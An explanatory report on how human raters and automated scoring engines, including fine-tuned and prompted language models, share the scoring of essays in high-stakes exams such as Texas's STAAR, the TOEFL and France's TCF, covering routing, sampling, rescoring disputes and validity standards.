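# Automated Scoring Alongside Human Raters in High-Stakes Exams

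## How people and machines score open-ended exam answers

Automated scoring is the use of software to score answers that test-takers compose themselves, such as essays, short written explanations or recorded speech. Testing specialists call such an answer a constructed response and the software a scoring engine. Any person or device with the answer key can score a multiple-choice question, but an essay has no answer key, so scoring it requires judging how good it is. Exam bodies that once gave this work to trained people alone now often share it between people and an engine.

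The arrangement matters most in high-stakes exams. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026), a study of a French language certificate, uses an older definition of such exams, in which outcomes such as "admission, promotion, placement or graduation are directly dependent on test scores". Scores can also have consequences for schools. Texas uses its annual tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), to help rate every public school and district from A to F, and low ratings can lead to closure or a state takeover. Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026) reported that eight districts were due to be under state control the following school year, six of them because of repeated failing ratings.

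### How trained people score

Human scoring starts from the construct, the knowledge or skill that the test's makers want to measure, and from a rubric, the written criteria an answer must meet for each score. The rubric for the STAAR long essay gives up to three points for developing and organising ideas and up to two for language conventions, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

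In England a rubric is called a mark scheme, and mark schemes vary greatly in how much judgement they require. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a January 2026 working paper for the exams regulator Ofqual, Williamson distinguishes schemes that name one correct answer, schemes that award a point for each creditworthy element, and schemes that describe levels of quality. With a levels-based scheme, the examiner picks the level that fits best and then a score within that level's range. When there is one correct answer, nearly all the expert judgement happens beforehand, when someone writes the question and decides which synonyms count, whereas much of the judgement for an extended essay happens during reading. The same examiner may also work differently from script to script. The research Williamson reviews suggests that a strong answer close to the mark scheme may only need to be matched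 against it, while a long or unexpected one needs scrutiny.

Raters (called examiners or markers in England) train before they score answers that count toward students' results. In Texas, educators first meet to agree on anchor responses, which are student answers from a field test that exemplify each score point. Raters study these, score practice sets with notes that explain each score, and then must pass a qualification set before they can score the exam. English exam boards run a similar exercise called standardisation, which trains examiners to apply the mark scheme as the principal examiner interprets it.

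Exam boards continue to check examiners during live scoring, usually by the method described in Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016). Senior examiners score some answers in advance, and the boards insert these "seeds" into each examiner's queue at intervals, typically at a rate of about 5%. The examiner scores each seed without knowing that it is one, and the board compares the two scores. Seeding takes less examiner time than having two people read everything. Ofqual (2019) reported that examiners score around 15 million scripts in three months. Most examiners are teachers, with an average of ten years' examining experience, according to a later letter from Ofqual. A second examiner will probably never see a given script unless it is selected for a quality check or the result is challenged.

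Raters still disagree after all this preparation. In the French certificate, the *Test de connaissance du français* (TCF), two raters independently score every written answer. Wilkens and colleagues assembled 27,683 of its essays, each placed by both raters on the European six-level scale, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. The raters chose the same level for 14,141 essays, or about 51%. They differed by one level on 12,750 and by two on 791. The sample does not represent the live exam, because the researchers balanced it across levels and excluded essays on which the raters disagreed and neither had picked the candidate's overall level. Excluding those essays removed some of the disagreement from the count.

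The 2018 update of *Marking consistency metrics* estimated how likely students in England were to receive the "definitive" grade, the one that senior examiners' scores would produce. The probability was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 0.95 in every qualification that Ofqual examined, the education magazine Tes reported. Two experienced examiners can honestly give the same essay scores a point apart, and the update accepts that some responses may have more than one legitimate score, so not all of the differences are errors. This makes it harder to build a scoring engine, because the human score it has to reproduce is one of several that a competent rater might have given.

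### Four kinds of engine

Every engine that scores written answers works on digital text, but students still write by hand in most of England's exams. The boards scan the scripts, so software would have to transcribe them before they could be scored. Williamson warns that transcription tools built on language models may replace a student's word with a more common or "corrected" one, which is a serious fault in an exam that gives credit for spelling.

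Scoring also differs by task. For an answer of two or three sentences, an engine has to credit the right content however the student phrases it. Research on essay engines, by contrast, has mostly dealt with essays of around 300 words, scored for the quality of the writing and hardly at all for content.

**Fixed rules.** Suppose the correct answer is "oxygen". The computer gives one point to students who typed it and none to the rest. Before the exam, people decide which misspellings to accept and whether to accept the chemical symbol, and these are the only decisions that require human judgement. The same answer always gets the same score, and anyone with the list of rules can see why. But if the list omits an acceptable answer, every student who gave that answer loses the point. Texas calls questions of this sort "text entry" items and keeps them separate from its scoring engine. Its content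 experts review the scores each year. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that the changes they made in 2026 raised the ratings of nine campuses and five districts.

**Hand-chosen features.** Here a formula replaces the list. The engine's builders choose measurable properties of a text, called features, and collect answers that human raters have already scored. A statistical procedure called regression then finds the weight for each feature that brings the formula's output as close as possible to the human scores across the whole collection. With three features the formula is

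score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

where each x is a measurement taken from the essay and each b is a number that the regression has fixed.

In the French essays, the frequency of errors correlated most strongly with the writer's level, at −0.79 (0 would mean no relation, and 1 or −1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.64 for vocabulary diversity, 0.60 for syllables per word, and 0.43 for sentence length. Working engines can use far more features than these; Williamson's illustration has 1,500.

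A feature-based engine depends on human judgement for both the raters' scores and the choice of features. Including response length as a feature may bring the engine's scores closer to human scores, even though most exams aren't meant to measure length. Once the weights are fixed, the same text always gets the same score, and if the formula is simple, an expert can explain exactly how that score was calculated. Updating the engine can change the score, however. Texas's program does not learn from one response to the next, as state officials stress, but the Texas Education Agency's study of its 2024 scoring describes reprogramming the engine with new human scores during the test window. An essay could in principle get different scores before and after such an update.

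**Networks trained on scored answers.** A neural network is a program made of layers of simple calculations, controlled by parameters that may number in the millions or billions. To train one to score essays, developers convert each essay into numbers and run them through the layers to get a predicted score. A training algorithm compares the prediction with the human score and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference, then repeats this over the whole set of scored answers. Developers don't have to choose which features of an essay to measure. Some start with an untrained network. Others start with a language model, such as Google's BERT, that has already been trained on a large body of general text, and train it further on scored exam answers, which is called fine-tuning.

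Human judgement influences these engines only through the scores in the training set. In Williamson's classification, a network trained from scratch always gives the same answer the same score, but a fine-tuned language model may not. Experts can inspect the parameters of both, but there are too many, combined in too many ways, for anyone to trace the reason for a score. Researchers can estimate which parts of an answer influenced its score, but Williamson cautions that the resulting explanations can mislead.

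Many scoring systems combine neural networks with hand-chosen linguistic features. Wilkens and colleagues compared eight designs, seven of which combined such features with a French model related to BERT, and found only small differences in performance. The network alone may already have learned most of what the features measure.

**Prompted language models**, the newest kind of automated scorer, don't need any scored answers. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish et al., 2024) describes two ways to use a large language model after its general training: fine-tuning, which changes its parameters, and prompting, which does not. A prompted model receives the rubric, an instruction to score and the student's answer as a single text, sometimes with a few scored examples, and generates a number as the score.

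Human judgement enters through the rubric and the prompt. As Williamson points out, it does not become part of the model, so the builders have to test whether the scores depend on the qualities the rubric names. The same answer may get different scores on different runs, and even the model's designers cannot trace how a score was produced. The approach is attractive because a single system might be able to score answers to any question. This is especially useful in England, where exam boards write new questions for each session and almost never try them out beforehand, so there are no scored answers for training other kinds of system.

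### One essay through two engines

Take an invented answer to the question whether schools should ban phones, scored from 0 to 5:

> Schools should ban phones. Phones distract students from there work. My brother failed a test because he was texting. Without phones, students would talk to each other at lunch and they would learn more.

A small feature-based engine might measure three things. The essay has 34 words in four sentences, so the average sentence is 8.5 words long. Thirty of the words are different, a diversity of 0.88. There is one error, "there" for "their", which comes to 2.9 errors per 100 words. Suppose that regression on a few thousand scored essays had produced this formula (the weights are invented as well):

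score = 1.0 + 0.10 × sentence length + 2.0 × diversity − 0.20 × errors per 100 words

The sum is 1.0 + 0.85 + 1.76 − 0.59, or about 3.0, so the essay gets a 3. If the student had spelled "their" correctly, the last term would be zero and the total would be 3.6, which the engine would round to 4. An expert can see exactly how much the misspelling lowered the total, and can also see that the formula doesn't account for meaning. Changing "failed a test" to "failed a moon" would affect none of the three measurements, so the score would stay at 3. Real engines are more sophisticated. According to an agency statement in Hays Free Press' *STAAR written answers to be graded by computer*, the Texas engine uses features associated with the meaning of a response as well as the quality of the writing.

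A prompted language model receives the rubric, an instruction to reply with a number from 0 to 5, and then the same essay. The software splits this text into words and word fragments, and the model computes a probability for each one that could come next. For example, it might give "3" a probability of 0.60, "2" 0.25 and "4" 0.10, with the rest spread across other options. A system set to choose the most likely option would then return a 3, while one set to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities would return a 2 about one time in four.

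With this model, there is no term to look up that shows how correcting the spelling would change the score. The correction affects the entire calculation, so the only way to learn its effect is to run the model again. The nonsensical "moon" would also change the probabilities, and quite possibly the score, because the probabilities depend on each word in its context. If a user asks for reasons, the model will generate a plausible explanation, such as that the answer takes a clear position but develops it little. The model generates that explanation in the same way as the score, and it doesn't necessarily describe the calculation that led to the 3.

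### From the 1960s to 2026

Automated essay scoring is much older than language models. Singla, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems*, trace it to Ellis Page, who argued in the 1960s that computers could score essays. The first engine designed for a high-stakes exam was e-rater, developed in the late 1990s for the GMAT, a business-school admission test. Engines then worked alongside human raters in the GRE, which graduate schools use for admission, and in the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. In 2018, Australia dropped a plan to machine-score writing in its national school tests after a critic showed that gibberish could earn near-perfect scores from commercial engines. Researchers were trying neural networks by 2016, but early trials of the language model BERT in 2019 and 2020 had disappointing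 results. In a 2023 experiment, GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, matched the reference score exactly on 52% of essays.

The TOEFL has increasingly moved scoring from people to software. Two people used to score each spoken answer. From August 2019, one person and an engine called SpeechRater did so, according to an announcement by the test's owner, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), quoted by the test-preparation blog TOEFL Resources. For the version in use since 21 January 2026, ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025) states that the organisation's own AI engine scores speaking and writing. Human ratings train the engine and "provide oversight", but the document gives no figure for how many answers people score. Sabancı University's *2026 TOEFL iBT* states that human raters and an engine both evaluate the responses, which could easily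 lead an applicant to think that a person scores every answer. Both accounts can be true if people score only a sample, as an earlier ETS document, also quoted by TOEFL Resources, described.

Other English tests adopted machine-only scoring earlier. Singla and colleagues listed the Duolingo English Test as machine-only in 2021, and Wilkens and colleagues, citing a 2019 company document, describe the Pearson Test of English the same way. Either test may have changed its scoring since. Williamson describes automated essay scoring as well established for the GRE.

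Utah and Ohio were using scoring engines by 2021, and Texas followed in December 2023. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas trained its engine on 3,000 responses that people had scored in two rounds, and that the state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers instead of about 6,000. The engine scores every English-language response first, and at least a quarter then go to human scorers, so up to three-quarters may receive a score that no person has checked. People score all the Spanish tests. More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) quotes an agency spokesman who put the extra cost of scoring everything by hand at $15 million to $20 million a year and described a system in which "human experts drive the scoring". People write the rubrics and score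 the training answers. The state will replace STAAR with three shorter tests in 2027–28.

People still mark England's school exams. The regulator, Ofqual, does not allow AI as the sole marker, but it encourages work on automated systems that check the quality of human scoring. In the French TCF, two people still rate every piece of writing, and a third rates it when the first two differ by more than one level.

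## Ways of combining human and machine scores

The phrase "human in the loop" tells students only that people take part somewhere in the scoring. It fits both the 2019 TOEFL, in which a person scored every spoken answer, and the Texas tests, in which most answers get a score that no person has checked. Whether anyone could have corrected a student's score depends on whether a person read the answer, whether that person already knew the engine's score, and whose score the exam body reported.

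### One essay, several results

Suppose an essay is worth up to 6 points. A trained rater who hasn't seen the engine's score would give it 4, and the engine gives it 2.

Some exams use the engine's score only to check the human rater's. The rater scores the essay without seeing the engine's score, and software then compares the two. If they differ by no more than a set amount, the exam body reports the rater's score and discards the engine's. Otherwise, a second rater scores the essay, a step called adjudication. For example, if the limit is one point and the rater gives a 4 but the engine gives a 2, the essay goes to a second rater. If that rater gives it a 5, the exam body might report 4.5, the average of the two human scores, leaving out the engine's 2.

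This saves nearly half the work if two people used to score everything. If one person did, it saves nothing and adds extra readings. This is the case in England, where most scripts have a single examiner. An engine could still widen the checks on examiners there, because the boards use seeds to test an examiner on about one answer in twenty, whereas an engine could produce a comparison score for every answer it can read.

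An exam body can also count both scores toward the result. If the rater gives an essay 4 and the engine gives it 2, the plain average is 3. A weighted composite that gives the rater three-quarters of the weight is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2, or 3.5. The argument for combining scores is that rater and engine errors are partly independent, so some of them cancel out. Shared errors don't. If the raters whose scores trained the engine scored long essays too high, the engine will probably do the same. The two scores will then agree, and nobody will send the essay to another reader.

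Averaging and checking both need a limit on how far two scores can differ before another person decides. Singla and colleagues described the TOEFL in 2021 as working this way, with the engine as second rater and another person resolving disagreements. The limit chosen greatly affects the workload. In the sample of 27,683 French essays that Wilkens and colleagues assembled, a third reading for every difference between the two raters would have required about 13,500 extra readings. A third reading only for differences of more than one level, the French certificate's rule, would have required 791. Rereading after every difference catches more errors, but it also takes a lot of experts' time on essays for which either score was defensible.

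The invented essay's score of 2 is less likely to be corrected if the engine scores first and people reread a random sample, an arrangement called a read-behind. With a 10% sample, the 2 has a nine in ten chance of standing. A read-behind can reveal that an engine is too harsh on a whole question, but it corrects few students' scores unless the exam body acts on what the sample reveals. Texas officials told the Austin Chronicle that if the engine does not reproduce human scoring well enough, they pause the scoring, reprogram the engine and rescore all the affected answers.

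With routing, the engine also scores first, but the exam body sends human raters the answers the engine is least likely to score accurately. If the system flags the essay, a rater gives it a 4; otherwise it keeps the engine's 2.

Under full human review, a person reads every essay with the engine's score beside it and can change the score or leave it alone. This may be a weaker check than a blind second score, because seeing the engine's score can pull the reviewer's judgement towards it. Students would probably still consider it the safest option, since a person looks at every answer. Full review saves labour only if reviewing takes less time than scoring, and reviewers can save that time by reading less carefully. Williamson acknowledges that it is difficult to add human review without losing the efficiency that made the engine attractive.

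She also mentions an arrangement in which experts monitor statistics on the machine's scores but do not read individual answers. They might notice that the average on one question has dropped sharply since last year, but they could not tell whether a particular student's score was wrong.

| Arrangement | What the person sees, and when | Whose score counts | Errors people can catch | Labour saved, compared with one human reading of everything |
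|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine checks a human score | Every answer, without the engine's score | The human raters' | A rater's error that opens a large gap with the engine's score | None; nearly half where two people used to score |
| Average of both scores | Every answer, without the engine's score | Both equally | Large gaps, through adjudication; averaging shrinks some smaller errors | As above |
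| Weighted composite | Every answer, without the engine's score | Both, in fixed proportions | As for the average | As above |
| Engine first, with a read-behind | A random sample, after the engine has scored | The engine's, except perhaps in the sample | Faults common enough to show in the sample | About 90% with a 10% sample |
| Routing | Selected answers, ideally without the engine's score | The rater's for routed answers, the engine's for the rest | Errors on answers that the system flags | About 75% if a quarter of answers go to people |
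| Full human review | Every answer, together with the engine's score | The reviewer's | Any error the reviewer notices | Only the time by which reviewing is quicker than scoring |
| Statistical monitoring | Averages and distributions, after scoring | The engine's | Widespread shifts, no individual errors | Nearly all |

Real systems mix these methods. Texas, for example, combines routing with a random sample, and since December 2025 it has added a second human reading for some students near a pass mark.

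### How routing works

Routing requires an estimate of how likely the engine's score for each answer is to match a human score. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and writing tests, explains how the state's contractor, Cambium Assessment, obtains that estimate.

Cambium's engine imitates a pair of human raters. Texas adds two raters' scores for each essay, so a student can get up to 6 points for ideas and 4 for conventions such as spelling, or 10 in all. Cambium trains one model to predict the first rater's score and another to predict the second's. Each model produces a probability for every possible score, and the engine combines these probabilities into probabilities for the total.

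Suppose that, for conventions, the first model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the second gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. There are three ways to reach a total of 2, so its probability is

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.37

A total of 3 has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.39. The engine reports 3, the most likely total, even though each model's most likely score is 1. A tiny change in the essay could have made the total 2.

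Cambium uses patterns in these outputs to estimate confidence. It records whether the engine's score matched the final human score on answers kept out of the engine's training. It then fits a probit regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict those matches. The regression gives each new answer a confidence value, and the system sends answers with values below the tenth percentile to people.

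A percentile threshold sets how many answers people will score, but it does not limit how many errors remain. It sends them about a tenth of the answers however accurate the engine is. The confidence estimate can also be wrong. Williamson warns that confidence measures from current AI systems do not necessarily reflect their accuracy in practice, so an exam body that wanted to use a prompted language model's confidence values to decide which answers go to human raters would first have to check those values against human scores.

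Separate rules deal with unusual answers. In Texas, these rules attach "condition codes", and three of the nine codes send an answer to an expert rater. One marks answers with many words that never appeared in the training sample. Another marks essays with suspicious scores, such as a very short essay that got more than the minimum or an essay that the two models scored more than a point apart. The third marks answers that resemble those that human raters gave a code.

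Experts gave zero to 97–100% of the answers flagged by the out-of-vocabulary code, so Cambium suggested that people might not need to read them in future. Experts' scores were much less predictable for answers flagged by the code for suspicious scores. Of 2,075 such essays in grade 6, experts gave zero for ideas to 48% and full marks to 7%.

The other six codes give an automatic zero, and no person sees the answer. They cover blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", answers mainly in Spanish, repeated text, essays of fewer than nine words, and essays in which at least 80% of the text matches the passage or the instructions. About a tenth of the 3.2 million essays in spring 2024 got a zero this way. Most of these zeros are probably right. But if a student quotes heavily to make a real argument and the essay gets a zero under the copying rule, neither the confidence threshold nor the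 random sample will send it to a rater.

Sending human raters the responses that the engine scored with the lowest confidence can catch more errors than sending them a random sample. Suppose an engine scores 100,000 responses and gets 8,000 wrong, and the exam body can afford to have people score 25,000 of them. A random 25,000 would contain about 2,000 of the errors, leaving about 6,000 among the other 75,000 responses, which is still an error rate of 8%. If the 25,000 with the lowest confidence contained 60% of the errors, people could correct 4,800, leaving 3,200 among the other 75,000, or 4.3%.

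The example assumes that people score every routed response correctly. If they got a tenth of the 25,000 wrong, they would add 2,500 errors to the 3,200. The engine made those 3,200 errors with high confidence, so its confidence values will not help anyone find them. But if people also scored a random 1,000 of the other 75,000 responses, they would expect to find about 43 errors and could estimate the error rate from that. An exam body therefore has reason to pay for a random sample, even though it is an inefficient way to correct scores.

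Low confidence is not the only sensible basis for choosing what people read. Singla and colleagues point out that an uncertain score on one answer may make no difference to the candidate's overall result. Their alternative, reward sampling, estimates how much the overall result would change if a person corrected the answer. For each score that a human might give, they multiply its probability by the size of the resulting change, and then add up the products:

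expected reward = Σ (probability of human score c, given machine score m) × (change in overall result if m became c)

The probabilities come from a table of how often each human score has occurred with each machine score in the past. For example, when the machine gave "low B1" on the European language scale, the human score was low B1 in 61% of cases and high B1 in 27%.

In their experiments with a BERT model, the machine alone got the overall result right for 66% of candidates. When people scored 20% of the responses, accuracy rose to 72% if the researchers chose those responses at random, 73% if they chose uncertain ones, and 82% if they used reward sampling. Choosing uncertain responses worked better on an artificial model that the researchers built as a test, raising accuracy to 90%, compared with 86% for reward sampling. The researchers treated the human score as the truth when calculating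 all these figures.

### What Texas found in 2024

Texas tried the engine before relying on it. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* describes a trial using answers from spring 2023, when people had scored everything. The engine rescored these answers after the results had gone out. The 2024 report covers live use, with 9,690,388 answers to 16 short questions and 8 essay questions across eight grades.

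The engine first used models that Cambium had trained on earlier field tests. A random sample of about 10% of answers went to human raters, and others went to them because of a condition code or low confidence. Raters did not see the engine's score, and their own score replaced it. A few days after testing closed, Cambium retrained the engine on the human scores available from the random sample, and the new version rescored all the answers. Any answer that either version flagged got a human score, so people scored 28.2% of answers, more than the planned quarter, and the engine alone scored the rest. The human share ranged from 23.6% on one essay question to 37.5% on another.

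Two people scored every routed essay. If their scores differed by more than a point on ideas or on conventions, an expert also scored the essay, and the expert's doubled score replaced both of theirs. For short answers, a second person scored 25%, and an expert resolved any difference between the two scores.

Cambium judged the engine against limits from earlier research, mainly a 2012 framework by D. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (not the Williamson who wrote the Ofqual paper). On short answers, the engine's rate of exact agreement with the final human score could be at most 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two people. Its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalises large gaps more, could be at most 0.10 below the QWK between two people. For essay totals, the QWK had to reach 0.70. On every question, the average machine and human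 scores had to be within 0.15 standard deviations of each other.

| Agreement in spring 2024 | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers: engine and final human score identical | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Short answers: two human raters identical | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Essays: engine and final human score identical, range across questions | 49% to 61% | 27% to 50% |
| Essays: QWK between engine and final human score, range across questions | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.38 to 0.76 |

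All 24 questions met the limits on the random sample, but most did not on low-confidence answers. The Texas Education Agency report treats this as a success because it suggests that the threshold picks out the answers that are hard to score. Two human raters also agreed less often on these answers than on the random sample, so sending an answer to a person did not guarantee a dependable score.

Nobody scored the unrouted answers by hand, so disagreement on them has to be estimated from the random sample. Combining the report's figures gives a rough idea of how well routing worked. On the short questions, low-confidence answers made up about 19% of the scorable answers outside the random sample but contained about 41% of the disagreements between engine and human, roughly twice what random selection would have caught. A person would have given a different score to about 9% of the answers that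 kept the engine's score, which is lower than the rate at which two people disagree.

The results for essays are less reassuring. By the same calculation, about 8% of the essays that kept the engine's score had a total for ideas that differed by at least 2 points, out of 6, from what human raters would have given. Human raters surely caused some of those gaps. The report doesn't say how often two separate pairs of human raters would differ by that much, so the engine's 8% can't be compared with a human rate.

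Both samples on which Cambium tested the engine probably overstate its accuracy a little. Cambium had used about 29% of the short answers and 17% of the essays in the random sample to retrain and check the engine, and an engine usually does better on answers from its own training set. To avoid this problem, Cambium also tested the engine on answers it had kept out of the training. One grade 10 question failed that test, with the engine matching the human score on 77.0% of answers while two people matched on 84.1%. But these answers were likely easier to score than most, because the scores available for retraining came mostly from answers on which two raters had agreed, according to a footnote.

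The report concludes that the hybrid design provides "accurate, reliable, and fair scoring", but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that, on most questions, the engine reproduced human scores about as closely as a second rater would have. Cambium was also evaluating its own product. It recommended getting human scores back sooner, since only 2,515 of the 41,233 grade 10 essays in the random sample had them in time to retrain or check the engine. As of July 2026, the list of studies on the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest* page included no later report on automated scoring of STAAR.

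The savings are clearer, although the published figures differ. The agency told the Austin Chronicle that it hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than the roughly 15,000 it hired in 2023, for a net saving of about $9.8 million. The Texas Tribune reported a much smaller reduction in 2024, of about 4,000 scorers. KSAT quoted the agency's spokesman as saying that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people.

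### When districts ask for a human score

After results come out, Texas school districts and parents can ask for a person to rescore a test. They pay $50 only if the score stays the same. A score cannot go down, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Requests on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. By late July 2025, with some requests still open, about 28% of that year's requests had raised a score. In 2026, about 21% of requests did, raising more than 13,300 scores.

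Dallas has been one of the heaviest users of rescoring. About 43% of its requests succeeded in 2024, 35% in 2025 and 34% in 2026. Its superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, said in 2025, "One time may be an outlier. I consider two times a pattern." Rescoring that year moved seven students at one high school from failing to passing English. The district estimated that rescoring raised the ratings of five of its schools in 2026.

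The districts did not choose their tests at random, so these results do not show that the engine gets a third of essays wrong. Arlington picked 4,370 tests by looking for students whose scores were out of line with their usual work, according to Audacy's *Arlington ISD plans appeal of STAAR test results*. The fee gives every district a reason to submit only tests whose scores seem likely to rise. According to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), 144 of 597 scores changed in Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City and three of four changed in Somerset, while three of 60 tests in Northside reached a higher performance level. Much of that variation may come from how each district chose its tests.

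Because districts choose which essays to submit for rescoring, many scores would rise even if people had scored every essay originally. In the 2024 random sample, two human raters gave different scores for ideas on about 36% of essays. If equally competent raters read all those essays again, some scores would rise and about as many would fall. But a district that submits essays with surprisingly low scores is mostly submitting ones that the first reader scored somewhat harshly. Since the rules don't allow rescoring to lower a score, any decreases are also missing from the results.

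The 2026 results are the best evidence that rescoring does more than correct a bad engine's mistakes. In the cases where the score rose, the engine had given 58% of the original scores and people had given 42%. The engine scored about 72% of all answers in 2024. If the 2026 split was similar, answers first scored by people appear over-represented among the increases. This does not show that people score worse, because the routing system sends them the hardest answers and the published totals don't show how many of the unsuccessful requests were for answers first scored by people.

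The third-grade results of 2025 are harder to dismiss. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests, and 85% received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases the gain was at least 4 points out of 10, far more than the usual one-point difference between raters. Across the state, about 70% of third-grade requests succeeded, compared with 28% for all grades at that stage. Districts had the same incentive to choose carefully in every grade, so selection alone doesn't explain the gap. Elizalde asked what had happened in third grade, and the question deserved an answer from the state.

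The agency attributes the changes to the natural variability of judging writing, which it points out affects human and machine scores alike. A Texas court took a similar view in July 2025, when it ruled against districts that had sued over the tests. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. He is correct, and the same limit applies to the agency's own evidence of agreement. The agency also stresses that fewer than 0.5% of open-ended answers on the reading tests changed in 2026. That figure is not an error rate, because nobody reread most of the other answers. Dallas's 34% is not an error rate either. A proper test would choose answers at random, hide the first score and let scores go up or down. The random sample from 2024 comes close to that, and it indicates that the engine does better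 than the rescoring results suggest.

Rescoring also depends on who can afford to risk the fee. The principal of the Dallas high school doubted that parents there would risk $50 on a rescore. More than 250 districts and charter networks submitted requests in 2026, but the North East district in San Antonio submitted none after deciding that it would not benefit.

The state has taken over part of the process from the districts. Since December 2025, it has automatically rescored the essay, free of charge, when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). Like reward sampling, this directs human time to cases where one point can change the outcome. Unlike the state's rule, however, Singla and colleagues' method gives equal weight to results that a correction would lower. Automatic rescoring affected 23% of Northside's reading tests in grades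 3 to 8. Officials in some districts said that the free rescoring left them money for more requests, and one said that their district had requested rescoring for students who were two points short.

### Different scorers for different students

Routing means that two students who take the same test may have different kinds of scorer. Students in the random sample are assigned to human scoring by chance. On one third-grade question worth 2 points, raters gave the answers in this sample an average of 0.81, while the engine gave the same answers 0.91. A child randomly assigned to human scoring could therefore expect to lose a tenth of a point. On the conventions part of the third-grade essay, the child could expect to gain, since raters averaged 1.54 out of 4 and the engine 1.39.

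The gaps were wider for low-confidence essays. Raters gave higher scores than the engine on conventions in grade 9 (2.27 against 1.83 out of 4) and lower scores on ideas in grade 4 (2.09 against 2.52 out of 6). Routing changed the affected students' expected scores, but not consistently in one direction.

One reply is that students have always had different scorers. When humans score every essay, some essays go to a lenient rater and others to a strict one, and usually nobody tells the students which. The third-grade gap of a tenth of a point was also the largest on any short question in the random sample, and it was still within the limit of 0.15 standard deviations. A stronger reply for low-confidence answers is that the engine is least reliable on them, so giving everyone the same scorer would mean knowingly leaving some students with its weakest scores.

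That second reply doesn't address the random sample, which exists to monitor the engine. An exam body could use the human scores in the sample only for monitoring and report the engine's scores, as it does for everyone else, but it would then knowingly issue scores that a trained rater had disagreed with. It could instead correct the engine when the sample shows a consistent gap on a question. This is easier than correcting thousands of raters because one program produces all the engine's scores on a question. Texas retrained its engine in 2024 before issuing final scores, and the third-grade gap is the difference that remained afterward.

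## Validity and the professional standards for automated scores

Texas's 2024 study found that, on most questions, an engine reproduced human scores about as closely as a second rater would have. Specialists in educational measurement would want more evidence before calling the scores valid, because an engine can match a rater's score even when that score is a poor measure of how well the student writes. Their main reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists. The 2014 edition appeared when automated scoring was only starting to become common, but *Technology-Based Assessment* (Bennett, LaMar and Mazzeo, 2025), a chapter in a standard handbook, still relied on it.

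### What validity means

The Standards define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. A test or scoring engine therefore can't be valid in itself. A company that advertises a validated engine still has to tell buyers which interpretation of the scores its evidence supports, on which test, and for what decision.

An essay score of 3 out of 5 may be good enough for a teacher deciding what a student should practise next, because the teacher will see more of the student's writing and can correct a wrong impression within a week. An immigration office that refuses a visa because of the same score won't get that chance. Bennett and colleagues make a similar distinction between instructional decisions, which are fairly easy to reverse, and consequential ones such as admission or certification, which often are not.

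The Standards describe five sources of validity evidence: what the test contains, how test-takers and raters go about their work, whether the parts of the test relate to one another as expected, how the scores compare with other measures, and what happens when people act on the scores.

The Standards contain little specifically about automated scoring and have no section on technology-based tests, though they hold computer tests to "the same requirements of technical quality as other tests". *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) identifies three places in them that deal with automated scoring. A developer who uses an algorithm to score complex answers should document the characteristics of answers at each score level and the theory and data that justify the algorithm. Whoever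 runs the scoring should document its accuracy. According to the commentary, a developer should have supporting data before launch, such as agreement with human raters. There should also be evidence that the algorithm is not biased against particular groups. Companies often keep their algorithms secret, but independent experts can review them under a confidentiality agreement.

### One essay, five inferences

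Michael Kane, an American measurement theorist, gave exam bodies a way to apply this definition. They first write down each step of reasoning between a student's answer and the decision based on it, then look for evidence for and against each step. Kane argued in 2013 that people who use standardised test scores make at least three inferences: from the answer to a score, from that score to how the student would do on similar questions, and from there to what the student can do outside the test. If one of these fails, good evidence for the others doesn't justify the decision.

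*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) sets out five areas of evidence that scoring engines need: the engine's fit with the purpose of the test (explanation), its agreement with human scores (evaluation), its scores' relation to independent measures (extrapolation), how well they generalise across tasks and test forms (generalisation), and their consequences (utilisation). The terms in parentheses are specialists' names for the corresponding inferences.

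The invented 34-word essay about banning phones, discussed earlier, received 3 out of 5 from a small engine. Suppose an applicant wrote that essay in an English test, and a university that requires a 4 rejects the applicant.

**Explanation** is the inference that the score of 3 reflects writing ability and not something that tends to accompany it. Test developers support it by linking the question and the rubric to the construct, and the engine's features to the rubric. An expert could check the three-feature formula from the earlier example in minutes and would object that none of its features measures whether the writer supports an opinion.

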